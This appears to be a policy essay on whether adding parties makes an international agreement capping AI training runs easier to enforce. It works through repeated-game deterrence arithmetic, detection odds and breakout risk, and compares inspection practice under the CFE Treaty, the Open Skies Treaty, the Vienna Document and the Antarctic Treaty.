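Daley distinguishes a secret cluster, which somebody has to find, from a training run spread across several companies or countries. In the second case, each part may be visible, and the difficulty is adding the parts up and working out who is responsible. Suppose the threshold for declaring a run is 10^26 operations, and a developer divides a run of 3 × 10^26 equally among data centres in four countries. Each country's regulator would see 0.75 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold, so all four could do their jobs properly and find nothing to report. The run would be slower because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, but the developer might accept that if the alternative was no run at all.

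National governments also differ in what they can police. Oye argues that a larger group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, or one too weak at home to detect other states' breaches and respond to them. With AI, a government may also be unable to supervise its own companies. If a ministry has nobody who understands a training cluster, it has to take the operator's word for what the cluster is doing. A company could then breach the agreement without its government having decided to, and threatening that government with punishment might achieve very little.

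But these data centres exist whether or not their host countries sign. A site outside the agreement is no easier to check than one inside it, and a new party would at least have to declare its sites and perhaps admit inspectors. The difficulty therefore comes from computing power spreading to more states, and is a poor reason to keep those states out. The exception would be an agreement that gave members easier access to chips, since a state with weak regulators could then acquire data centres it could not supervise.

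If a developer split a training run among four countries, a common inspectorate that received every declaration could add the parts together, provided the parties also reported runs well below the threshold. National regulators could do the same by pooling their reports if they all identified customers in the same way, so that one developer didn't appear under four names. An inspectorate could also lend engineers to governments that had none, but it would still struggle to find undeclared sites.

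Some researchers would rather start with a small group. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike and so closely integrated that checking them would expose too many secrets. Instead of a universal treaty, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to lucrative markets. Unlike a cap on computing power, these standards would not limit the size of training runs.

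Oye sees two drawbacks to reducing the number of players. The gains from cooperation usually shrink, and the states left outside may try to undermine the arrangement if it harms them. Leaving states out weakens some agreements more than others. A country in a trade war can open its market to a single partner and still benefit. An embargo on a critical technology is much more fragile, since one supplier that refuses to take part can sell the target what everyone else is withholding. A cap on training runs resembles the embargo, because if one well-equipped country stayed outside, a developer could rent the computing power there that every member had refused to provide.

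## Why might more parties make an agreement easier to enforce?

A government that cheats on nine partners risks losing the cooperation of all nine, so together they may deter a breach that none of them could deter alone. In *Multilateral Cooperation in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pahre (1994) used a formal model to argue that one agreement among many states may achieve what an equivalent series of two-party agreements can't. He was disagreeing with nearly all scholars of international relations, who, he observed, thought cooperation easier between two states than among many. He tried several methods of enforcement and illustrated the argument with the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe after the Second World War.

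The argument depends on the parties facing the same choice repeatedly, because each then has to consider how the others will treat it after a breach.

### When every partner retaliates

Suppose a party could gain *g* once by cheating. While it keeps its promises, each partner's cooperation gives it a benefit *v* each period (such as a year), perhaps because the partner sells it chips or holds back its own training runs. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, a benefit that arrives one period later is multiplied by a discount factor *δ*, which is between 0 and 1 because governments are impatient and the arrangement might end for other reasons. If a partner stops cooperating for good, the cheat loses *δv* in the next period, *δ²v* in the one after that, and so on, for a total of *δv*/(1−*δ*).

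If only one partner retaliates, cheating doesn't pay as long as

δv/(1−δ) ≥ g

In an agreement with n parties, the cheat has n−1 partners. If they all retaliate, the condition becomes

(n−1)δv/(1−δ) ≥ g

If δ = 0.8, v = 1 and g = 10, a party gains 10 by cheating. It would lose 4 if one partner stopped cooperating with it, so it cheats. It would lose 12 if three partners did, so it keeps its promise. Each partner can do no more harm than before, but the three together can do enough to deter cheating.

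The more partners a party has, the less it must care about the future before it will comply. With the same numbers, δ has to be at least 0.91 if there is one partner, 0.77 if there are three and 0.53 if there are nine. A larger group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, as Oye worried, but it is also better able to deter such a state.

Permanent punishment is a strong assumption. If partners resumed cooperation after three periods, the cheat would lose only about 2 per partner, and deterring it would take six partners instead of three.

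Faster detection and retaliation also make an agreement easier to enforce. *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999) suggests interpreting the length of a period as the time it takes to observe a partner's policy and respond. Suppose the gain of 10 comes from a year's undetected head start and builds up evenly. If the other side needed only three months to detect the cheating and retaliate, the cheater would gain 2.5 and then lose about 4.4, even with a single partner. One quick partner would thus be as effective a deterrent as three slow ones. The gains from real training runs probably don't build up this evenly, since a model may be of little use until its training is nearly complete.

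Other parties can punish a breach only if they know about it. Yet cooperation can in theory survive even if each party sees only its own dealings. A party that is cheated stops cooperating with everybody, those parties do the same, and distrust spreads until the whole arrangement collapses. Fear of that collapse keeps everyone honest. But the remaining parties would have every reason to quietly resume cooperating, and a would-be cheat might count on that.

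A common inspectorate is a less drastic solution. Maggi sees a similar role for the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can't enforce agreements itself but can establish that one country has broken a promise to another and tell the other members. Those members can then retaliate against only the offender.

The other parties may not want to punish a violator, which is the sanctioning problem again. The rules could treat a refusal to punish as a breach, so that a party that refused would risk punishment itself. Expelling a violator raises a similar difficulty, because the remaining members also lose a partner. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) acknowledges that this loss casts doubt on whether members would carry out the threat, but shows that the threat can still sustain cooperation. Joining an embargo would still hurt a country that makes most of its money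 from chip exports, and the other parties might have to compensate it.

### When extra partners add nothing

In the example, the cheat gained 10 however many partners it had. But a cheat with more partners may also have more parties to take advantage of. If it gains g from each of them, its total gain is (n−1)g, and the condition is

(n−1)δv/(1−δ) ≥ (n−1)g

The n−1 cancels, which leaves the condition for one partner. Maggi credits this result to Bendor and Mookherjee (1990), who proved in *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation* that third-party sanctions add nothing in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players when all relations are alike and independent of one another. According to Maggi, B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston found in the same year that two identical firms colluding in several unconnected markets similarly gain nothing by threatening to retaliate in all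 of them at once, because a firm that expects retaliation everywhere might as well cheat everywhere.

Part of the gain from cheating may be fixed while the rest grows with the number of partners. Suppose the gain is 7 plus 3 for each partner. With one partner it is still 10, but deterring cheating now takes seven partners instead of three. If each partner added 4 or more to the gain, no number of partners would be enough.

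The gain from a secret training run seems closer to fixed, because the run would have to happen only once and the resulting lead would be worth most against the few countries that could otherwise compete. A new party without a leading AI developer would therefore add little to the gain from cheating, but it could add a lot to the punishment if it made chips or hosted data centres that the cheater needed. The hardest new party for enforcement is probably a serious competitor, because its restraint makes a secret lead more valuable. Leaving that competitor out would usually be worse, though, since it would then be free to race.

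The result changes when relations are unequal, because a third country can then help deter offences that the victim cannot deter alone. Maggi models three countries placed around a triangle, each with a trade deficit with the neighbour on its right and a surplus with the neighbour on its left. The country with less to lose from a trade war is the more powerful of a pair, so each country is stronger than its right-hand neighbour and weaker than its left-hand one. In the extreme case, where each country buys only from the right and sells only to the left, it would gain from a trade war with the neighbour on its right. No two countries could then keep trade open by threatening each other, but three could to some extent, because the neighbour on the left would punish an offence against the neighbour on the right.

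In an invented example, a party can gain 6 by cheating on each of two partners. It would lose 1 per period from one partner's retaliation and 3 per period from the other's. With δ = 0.8, these losses come to 4 and 12.

| | Gain from cheating | Cost of retaliation | Does the party comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the weaker partner alone | 6 | 4 | No |
| Towards the stronger partner alone | 6 | 12 | Yes |
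| Towards both, if both retaliate together | 12 | 16 | Yes |

The stronger partner has more leverage than it needs to deter cheating against itself, and joint punishment lets it use the excess to protect the weaker partner. If both partners were weak, the party would gain 12 and lose 8 by cheating on both, so it would cheat.

This suggests that the United States and China would gain least from others' help in restraining each other, provided each can hurt the other about equally. A smaller party worried about one of the two leaders would gain most. It might be unable to punish that leader by itself, but it could rely on the other leader, or on a group of suppliers, to respond on its behalf.

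In Maggi's model, third-party sanctions are needed only when a strong country cheats a weak one, and making them harsher stops helping beyond a certain point. Third parties should use the mildest sanctions that still work if monitoring is slightly imperfect and punishing costs them slightly more than it costs the victim. Payments between countries can reduce some of the imbalance but can't fully replace joint enforcement. Maggi adds in a footnote that if monitoring by everyone costs more than monitoring by pairs, joint enforcement is worthwhile only when the imbalances are large enough. The same condition would apply to an AI agreement, whose inspections would be expensive.

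Maggi also considers a country that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, so that nobody can establish whether it broke the rules. He finds that this needn't weaken enforcement, as long as the institution can tell everyone about the refusal and they punish that instead. An AI inspectorate could likewise report that a government had closed a data centre to it, without knowing what was inside. But a government with real secrets to protect might also refuse access, as Iraq did, so the parties would have to agree in advance which refusals were legitimate.

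Trade disputes provide some evidence that a wider membership helps enforcement, but not much. Maggi, writing in 1999, reports that WTO members had never openly imposed joint sanctions, although members of its predecessor threatened the United States with them in 1951 over quotas on dairy imports. He also describes several disputes in which a strong country withdrew a policy after a weaker country complained, even though the strong country could easily have ignored the complaint. He interprets these cases as signs of pressure from the wider membership, but admits that the evidence is anecdotal. Strong countries can have other reasons to back down, including objections from their own importers.

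### Why larger groups may still fail to cooperate

The condition for cooperation can hold without anybody cooperating. Each party also has to believe that the others will go along.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Each game lasted a minute on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. The experimenters kept the payoffs from universal cooperation, universal defection and acting alone the same for every group size, so the repeated-game condition was as easy to satisfy in a group of nine as in a pair.

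Pairs cooperated 57% of the time and groups of nine only 13%. With practice, cooperation in groups of three rose by about 45 percentage points from the first third of the session to the last, but groups of four or more showed no such improvement.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the difference to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. If every other player has an even chance of cooperating at first, one partner will do so half the time, but eight partners will all do so only once in 256 attempts. A single defection can end everyone's cooperation. In the basic version of the game, a player facing these odds needs a δ of at least 0.67 to prefer cooperating in a pair, and at least 0.996 in a group of nine. The players' actual δ was even higher, but most of the large groups still failed to cooperate.

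This result is a serious reason to doubt that an agreement will enforce itself just because it has many members, but it is weak evidence about groups with an inspectorate. The participants could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they couldn't punish a defector without harming everyone else. They were also strangers in a one-minute game who hadn't negotiated a treaty. Governments that spend months agreeing on definitions, inspection rights and penalties would know far more about one another's intentions.

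More parties can make a deal harder to negotiate, because more governments might hold out for better terms. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* separates the problem of choosing a deal from the problem of enforcing it, which states face only after they have solved the first. If they expect the deal to last, they have more reason to comply but also more reason to hold out.

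### Linking AI to other issues

Two governments can also increase what a cheater stands to lose by linking their AI agreement to other arrangements between them, which is called issue linkage. Suppose the United States and China had three arrangements, each worth 1 per period to the party considering cheating, and a breach of one would end all three. The cheater would lose 12, as much as if three partners each withdrew from one arrangement. Issue linkage can therefore substitute for additional parties.

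Linkage has the same limitation, because a government that expected to lose all three arrangements might cheat on all three and gain from each. It works best if one arrangement is very tempting to break and the others are valuable but hard to exploit.

Linkage also requires a benefit that can still be withdrawn. The United States already restricts Chinese access to certain advanced chips, so it can't threaten to cut off those chips. It could create new leverage by offering to relax the restrictions while China complied, but American officials who regard the chips as a security risk would object. Linkage also creates the risk that a dispute over something else, such as farm exports, could end an AI agreement that both sides were keeping.

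Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argues that governments want regimes partly because these provide information and make agreements easier to reach. Demand grows as issues become more numerous and more dependent on one another. Two states with a single matter to settle can manage with a one-off deal, but without a regime, ten states with overlapping interests in chips, data centres and exports would have to negotiate many deals that might contradict one another. Once they have a secretariat, agreed definitions and a way to settle disputes, the next deal is easier to reach.

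Some evidence suggests that agreements encourage further agreements. Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, analyzed two-party treaties on many subjects as a network and found that two states were more likely to sign an agreement if they already had agreements with the same third countries. His explanation is that existing agreements give other governments information about whether a state is trustworthy and what terms it prefers.

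States with partners in common often resemble each other in other ways, so the effect of the network itself is hard to isolate. Kinne's work also concerns how agreements form, and a state may sign a treaty easily and break it later. His findings support the idea that Washington and Beijing would learn something useful from each other's dealings with, say, Japan or South Korea, but they are weaker evidence that either would keep a promise about training runs.

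### More observers

Additional parties can also make a breach more likely to come to light. If each of *k* observers has a chance *p* of detecting it, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each observer independently has a 20% chance of detecting a breach, at least one of four observers would detect it 59% of the time, and at least one of nine would do so 87% of the time.

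By the same formula, inspectors are more likely to detect a violation if they check more items. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of an attacker who slips 1,000 compromised chips into a production line where inspectors test one chip in every 1,000. The inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of the compromised chips. A larger breach leaves more evidence to find, and a training run split among several countries leaves evidence in each of them.

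Governments are unlikely to be fully independent observers. Allies may use the same satellites or rely on the same informant. If nine governments had only three separate sources between them, the chance of detection would be 49% instead of 87%. A cheat could also find a way to hide the breach from every observer. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this, and each observer's overall chance of success remains 20%. Nine observers would then detect the breach 67% of the time, and adding more could not raise the chance above 70%.

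Observers may also free-ride on each other and make less effort. The last column of the table shows what happens if each observer makes only half the effort and has a 10% chance of success.

| Observers | Independent, 20% each | 30% chance that the breach is hidden from everyone | Independent, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 19% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% | 34% |
| 9 | 87% | 67% | 61% |

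Nine half-hearted observers are still three times as likely to detect a violation as one diligent observer. Free-riding would have to be extreme, cutting each observer's chance of detection to about 2.5%, before the nine together did no better than the one diligent observer.

Better detection makes punishment more effective. In the earlier example, three partners were enough to deter cheating, but only because they were certain to find out. If each partner instead has a 20% chance of detecting a breach, and all of them punish it when any one does, three partners have a 49% chance of catching it between them. The cheat then expects to lose about 6 and gain 10. With five partners, the chance of detection rises to 67% and the total punishment to 20, so the expected loss is about 13, which is enough to deter cheating. Each new partner increases both the chance of detection and the punishment.

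Adding observers also makes false alarms more likely. With the 1% chance of a mistaken accusation used earlier, one observer is 20 times as likely to accuse a cheat as an honest party, but the chance that at least one of nine observers makes an accusation is only about 10 times as high for a cheat as for an honest party. The parties should therefore treat an accusation by one member of a large group as a reason to investigate before they punish anyone.

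The parties would also have to share what they found. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, national intelligence agencies would look for violations and report them to an international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology. Some channels for sharing secrets already exist. *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* (Kinne, 2018) reports that nearly a thousand two-party defence cooperation agreements were in force, and agreements of this type help governments exchange classified information. An agency would still hesitate to give the details to a body whose staff included citizens of the accused state.

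### If a breakout is decisive

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limit. If a breakout gave the violator lasting control over the other parties, they could not punish the violator in later periods. The left side of the repeated-game condition would then be zero, however many partners there were.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive advantage. It would have to produce a very fast or abrupt leap in military power, because other states could keep up with a gradual one. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer threaten retaliation. If both conditions held, other states would have to act before the project was complete, possibly by attacking it.

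Most breaches would presumably fall somewhere between a harmless head start and world domination. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the release of successive AI systems to rounds of a repeated game. On that view, parties can still punish a breach as long as there are further generations to compete over, but nobody knows in advance which generation would decide the competition.

To see roughly how much this uncertainty matters, suppose that cheating in the example still brings 10 at once but also has some chance of a decisive victory worth another 100, and that partners can punish only if the victory doesn't happen. Three partners can then deter cheating only if the chance of victory is below about 2%, while nine can deter it up to about 19%. More parties therefore give some protection against a breakout that might fail, but none against one that is certain to succeed.

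*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* analyses the decisive case with two players. Any detected breach starts an unrestricted race, and the winner takes everything unless the race ends in catastrophe. If continued cooperation has a value of 1, cheating doesn't pay as long as

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

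The report assumes that winning is worth 1.5 and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A party would then have to be at least 74% sure of winning before it cheated. Fast detection would keep its chances close to even, because the other side could start racing almost immediately. With the same value for winning, a catastrophe risk above one in three would make cheating unattractive even to a party that was certain to beat its rival. (The report gives a threshold of two in three, but its own inequality implies the lower figure.)

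The deterrent here is the race that would follow a breach, and additional parties can strengthen it by lowering each party's chance of winning. If ten equally capable parties all started racing, each would begin with about a 10% chance, compared with 50% if there were only two. Eight new members far behind the United States and China would hardly change the leaders' odds, but they could help by noticing the breach early or by withholding chips before the training run was finished, if there was enough time.

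Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the leaders' own incentives. They argue that the risks of war and of losing control of AI make the race resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. Informed governments would therefore need reassurance more than the threat of punishment. Additional observers could provide that reassurance even if they could not retaliate.

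### Which new parties would help

Real partners differ in how much a cheat would miss them. Imagine an agreement with ten parties, one of which considers cheating for a gain of 10. Two of its partners are major suppliers, and losing either would cost it 3 per period. The other seven would cost it only 0.1 each. All nine watch for breaches, and the cheat has the 30% chance of hiding from everyone used above. With δ = 0.8:

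| Who watches | Who punishes | Chance of detection | Total punishment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major suppliers | Two major suppliers | 34% | 24 | 8 |
| All nine partners | All nine partners | 67% | 26.8 | 18 |
| All nine partners | All except one major supplier | 67% | 14.8 | just under 10 |

The two suppliers can't deter the breach by themselves. Adding the seven smaller parties hardly increases the punishment, but it nearly doubles the chance of detection, which is enough to deter the breach. This estimate of detection is generous, since few smaller parties would have intelligence services as good as those of the major suppliers. Some might still have useful information of their own, such as customs records or the electricity use of a data centre on their territory.

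In the last row, eight of the nine partners are still willing to punish the cheat, but the agreement fails because one major supplier isn't. The more of the leverage one party holds, the more the agreement depends on that party's willingness to use it. That dependence would be severe for advanced chips, because most of them come from TSMC.

New parties make an agreement easier to enforce if they bring leverage or information that the existing members lack, and if this outweighs what they add to the gains from cheating. They must also be told who cheated, be willing to punish the cheater, and have enough time after the breach to do so. A country that makes essential chip components but has no frontier developer of its own would be an excellent new member by this standard. A country with no relevant sites, leverage or information to share would add very little to enforcement, even though it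 would count as much as any other member in the formula for monitoring pairs.

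## How have states inspected one another in treaties with many parties?

States have successfully inspected one another under treaties with dozens of members, but no such treaty has had every member regularly inspect every other. Around the end of the Cold War, European governments set up the most elaborate inspection arrangements to check one another's armies. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum that includes the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, hosts one of these and helped run a much smaller one in the Balkans.

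| Agreement | Parties | Possible pairs | What limited the inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | 30 | 435 | Two groups of states and a quota for each party |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 34 at its largest | 561 | A flight quota for each party |
| Vienna Document (1990, last revised in 2011) | 57 | 1,596 | Three inspections a year in each state |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 29 with inspection rights | 406 | Little demand |
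| Florence agreement (1996) | 5 | 10 | Quotas |
| Border-forces agreement between China and its neighbours (1997) | 5 | 10 | Four parties acting as one side |

### Two groups of states

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, attack helicopters and combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO's VCC*, a history of how NATO prepared for the inspections, notes that the treaty names neither alliance and refers only to two "groups of states".

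The 22 signatories could form 231 pairs, but only 96 of those had one state from each group. After the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up, the treaty had 30 members, 14 of them in the eastern group. Of the 435 possible pairs, 224 then had one state from each group.

The treaty let each party inspect any other member of its own group up to five times a year. It also let each group decide how to divide the inspections among its members.

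### One state's quota

The treaty's inspection rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, required each party to declare its "objects of verification". Most were regiments, brigades, air wings and similar units that held treaty weapons, but storage sites and military airfields could also count. If two regiments shared a base, inspectors had to use two inspections to check both.

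A party's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept, was a percentage of its objects. Poland declared 134 of them in February 1991, according to a study of the treaty by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Counting only Poland's own units and rounding to whole numbers, its obligations were:

| Period | Share of objects | Inspections Poland had to accept | Of these, challenge inspections at most |
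|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 27 | 4 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 13 | 2 |
| The following 120 days | 20% | 27 | 4 |
| Each year after that | 15% | 20 | 5 |

Poland couldn't refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it could refuse a challenge inspection, which in this treaty meant a search of up to 65 square kilometres of territory outside the declared sites. Any challenge inspection it accepted counted towards the same total as inspections of declared sites.

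No single party could take more than half of another's quota in a calendar year, so Germany, for example, could carry out at most 10 of the 20 annual inspections of Poland. The limit of five inspections within a group was meant to stop a state's friends from using up its quota with undemanding visits and leaving nothing for its rivals. SIPRI calculated that the six eastern states could in principle inspect one another 150 times a year, though the treaty did not allow them to do so merely to keep NATO out.

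The danger was greater for countries with small quotas. Four of Poland's former allies, making five visits each, could have filled its whole quota of 20. On the 1991 figures, the Soviet Union would have had to accept about 137 inspections a year in the final period, and its five former allies could have taken only 25. The rule therefore worked best for the Soviet Union, the country that most worried NATO. Because the smaller states had small quotas, the ceiling for the eastern group as a whole was closer to 110 than 150.

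### Why extra inspectors did not mean extra inspections

The 22 signatories declared 3,406 objects. If each had visited every foreign object once a year, they would have made 71,526 visits. Limiting visits to the opposite group would have cut the total to 35,506. A quota of 15% brought it down to about 511. The quotas were the main limit on the number of visits, while the division into two groups mainly determined where inspectors went.

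They also made the number of inspections grow with the size of the armies rather than the number of pairs of states. At the 15% rate, a new member with 50 objects, as many as Belgium had, would have added seven or eight inspections a year, however many parties there already were, and one with no objects would have added none.

Inspectors saw little of what they were checking. At 15% a year, they would visit the average unit about once every seven years, and a government that hid extra tanks in one regiment had an 85% chance of getting through the year undetected. If it spread them across ten regiments, inspectors had about an 80% chance of visiting at least one. This suited the treaty's purpose. SIPRI found that governments aimed to detect militarily significant violations and accepted that they couldn't track every piece of equipment.

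An AI agreement could not rely on this as safely, because a single training run at one data centre might be the violation that mattered. But it would cover far fewer sites than the CFE Treaty covered regiments, so inspectors might be able to visit all of them.

Surprise partly made up for how infrequent the inspections were. An inspecting party gave at least 36 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after its team had landed. The host then normally had nine hours to get the team there. Up to nine inspectors could spend 48 hours at a declared site. A team could stay for at most ten days, which was enough for six inspections under the treaty's formula of 48 hours for the first and 36 for each one after it.

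Hosts could protect secrets by covering sensitive equipment and by keeping inspectors out of rooms whose doors were no more than two metres wide, too narrow for a tank. Inspectors have no such simple test for telling the permitted contents of a data centre from the forbidden ones.

### The trouble with counting units

Negotiators argued at length over how to calculate the inspection quotas. According to SIPRI, NATO wanted a formula based on a country's area and the amount of equipment in it, while the Warsaw Pact preferred to count units, storage sites and training camps. Independent estimates suggested that NATO's formula would lead to about 800 inspections a year on the eastern side and 350 on the western side. NATO officials objected that counting units would distort the quotas, because some states had many sites with few weapons and others had a few sites with many weapons. The two sides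 eventually agreed to set the quotas as a percentage of declared objects.

American officials and Soviet negotiators had both expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,500 objects, but the data it supplied in November 1990 listed only about 900. The Soviet Union had moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet diplomats said that many support units no longer held any weapons covered by the treaty and so no longer counted. Because the number of inspections depended on the number of declared objects, the Soviet Union had to accept only about 180 inspections in the first 120 days, down from about 300. The American inspection agency cut its planned number of teams from 16 to eight.

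Similarly, if a party's inspection quota under an AI agreement depended on its number of data centres, it could concentrate its chips in one huge site and have to accept very few inspections. A quota based on the number of chips would be harder to manipulate, provided the other parties could check the count.

### How NATO shared out the visits

NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee in May 1990, six months before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was signed. The committee had two representatives from each member state and a small staff. It acted by consensus, so it could not overrule any member. It divided the available inspections among NATO members, kept a common database and helped governments compare their findings.

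Scheduling was difficult because the treaty allowed only one inspection team at a site at a time and generally no more than two in a country or a Soviet military district. The committee drew up a grid with the eastern countries and military districts along one side and three-day blocks along the other. Each government signed up for the slots it wanted, and the staff then negotiated over the many clashes, which arose because most NATO members wanted to inspect Russia. Fewer wanted to inspect Ukraine, and interest in the other states was considerably lower.

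Without the committee, governments would therefore have concentrated their inspections on the same one or two countries. The committee could spread inspections across more countries because NATO members already trusted one another enough to rely on each other's reports. A group of states that only shared a rival might not be able to do this.

Even within NATO, states shared only some of their intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a paper written for the US Congress, listed pressure on the United States to share sensitive intelligence data as one of the issues likely to arise. SIPRI notes that satellites and similar means of verification belonged mainly to the United States and the Soviet Union, and that the treaty needed thorough inspections largely because it had so many parties. Inspections let the allies collect evidence themselves.

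According to the Federation of American Scientists, Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany pressed for joint training, joint teams and shared data among all the signatories, including the former eastern group. The treaty already allowed a team to include inspectors from several countries, as long as one party took responsibility for it.

The parties inspected one another often at first. NATO (1993) reports about 450 inspections between July and November 1992, some by multinational teams. The two-party INF Treaty allowed more than 250 in its first year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so thirty states were not vastly harder to inspect than two. But the work was substantial enough that every European signatory set up a verification agency or a dedicated military office. By May 2003, the total had passed 3,500, according to NATO (2003), or a little over 300 a year.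 The final total was almost 6,000, according to NATO's *Conventional arms control* (2026), which implies the average over the next twenty years was less than half the earlier rate.

### How the CFE Treaty came apart

The parties took disputes to a Joint Consultative Group, which met in private twice a year for up to four weeks at a time. Any party could also call an extra session, which had to open within 15 days. The group was suited to disputes over definitions and data, but the larger disputes ended in political bargains. In 1996, for example, Russia promised to destroy equipment that had been moved beyond the Urals, and the parties relaxed the limits on the treaty's southern and northern flanks for some Russian and Ukrainian districts.

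A revised treaty followed in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it because Russia had not fully withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007. NATO members tried to negotiate for four years, then stopped meeting certain obligations towards Russia in November 2011. They still met those obligations in full towards all other parties.

Oye's prisoners had no targeted punishment like this one. It was possible because the parties inspected one another, so a government could close its bases to one country's inspectors and still admit everyone else's. A government can't apply the limits themselves selectively, because it has the same number of tanks whichever neighbour is counting. A cap on training runs would also be impossible to apply selectively.

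Russia stopped attending the consultative group in 2015 (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023) and withdrew from the treaty in 2023. NATO members then suspended the whole treaty from 7 December that year. The US State Department, quoted by the Arms Control Association, argued that the United States should not remain bound by limits that no longer bound Russia, and said suspension would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova also suspended the treaty.

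Poland and several other members of the eastern group had joined NATO long before Russia left the CFE Treaty, so the treaty's two groups no longer matched any real division. Most of the hundreds of possible pairs of states remained, but the states in them had little reason to fear one another. An AI agreement with ten parties could probably survive the loss of a minor member, as the CFE Treaty survived Russia's partial absence for 16 years. It would probably not survive the loss of the United States or China, even with the other pairs intact.

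### Flights over each other's territory

The Open Skies Treaty, which entered into force in 2002, let its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. Each party had to accept a set number of flights each year, called its passive quota, and could make up to the same number, called its active quota. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, no state could use more than half of another's passive quota. Spain, for example, had to accept four flights a year, so no country could make more than two of them.

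The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, a copy of one of the treaty's annexes, lists the original quotas. The United States had to accept 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus as a group. Germany, Britain, France and several others each had to accept 12, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg shared a quota of six. Because of this grouping, there were 21 quotas for 24 states.

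The annex also lists who first planned to fly over whom. It includes only 57 of the 420 one-way pairings possible among the holders of 21 quotas, or about one in seven. Of the 89 planned flights, 54 were by or over Russia and Belarus. No NATO member asked to fly over another. Iceland and Portugal asked for no flights, and nobody asked to fly over them. No rule produced this pattern, and the Berlin research centre BITS (2018) stresses that the treaty's rights and duties applied regardless of alliances. Governments planned no flights for most pairings because they had nothing to learn from them.

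The treaty also let any party obtain copies of the images from any flight. A country with no suitable aircraft could therefore study Russian bases without flying over them. Two parties could share a flight, as the United States and Canada planned to do over Ukraine. Photographs are easy to share because they are as useful to other governments as to the one that took them, and the parties had agreed in advance which cameras the aircraft could carry. Inspectors' impressions of what an AI company's engineers were working on would be much harder to share.

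The parties to the Open Skies Treaty have made more than 1,500 flights since 2002, but they had no good way of settling disputes about territory. In May 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia offered to let other parties fly over the peninsula during their flights over Russia. They refused, according to BITS, because no other party recognised Crimea as Russian, so nobody flew over it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left the following year. The treaty remains in force among the other parties, but the two countries that left had the largest quotas.

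### A cap for every state, and a right that few use

The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, covers all 57 OSCE states. According to the OSCE, they exchange information about their forces each year, announce large exercises in advance and each accept up to three inspections a year. There are 3,192 possible pairings of an inspecting state with an inspected one, but the limit of three inspections per state means that at most 171 of these pairings can involve a compulsory inspection in any one year. The encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document* gives an average of 90 inspections a year from 1992 to 2012, and 45 evaluation visits, which check the information that a state has supplied about its units.

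A flat cap is much simpler than a percentage, and a government can't reduce it by reorganising its army. But it sets the same limit for Russia and Luxembourg. It also leaves a state with no right to inspect a country that three others have already visited, even if the state's suspicion is new and serious.

When suspicions became serious, the document's procedures could do little. In April 2021, Ukraine used them to ask Russia to explain military activity near the Ukrainian border. Ukraine later requested a meeting, which Russian officials did not attend. NATO says that Russia, citing the Covid pandemic, stopped observing the document altogether after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

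The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and nuclear explosions. It sets no inspection quotas. Any consultative party (a member with a vote, generally gained by doing serious research there) may send observers to any station at any time, and the host may not refuse. The 29 consultative parties could form 812 pairings of an inspecting state with an inspected one, but a handful of countries have carried out most of the inspections and many have never made one.

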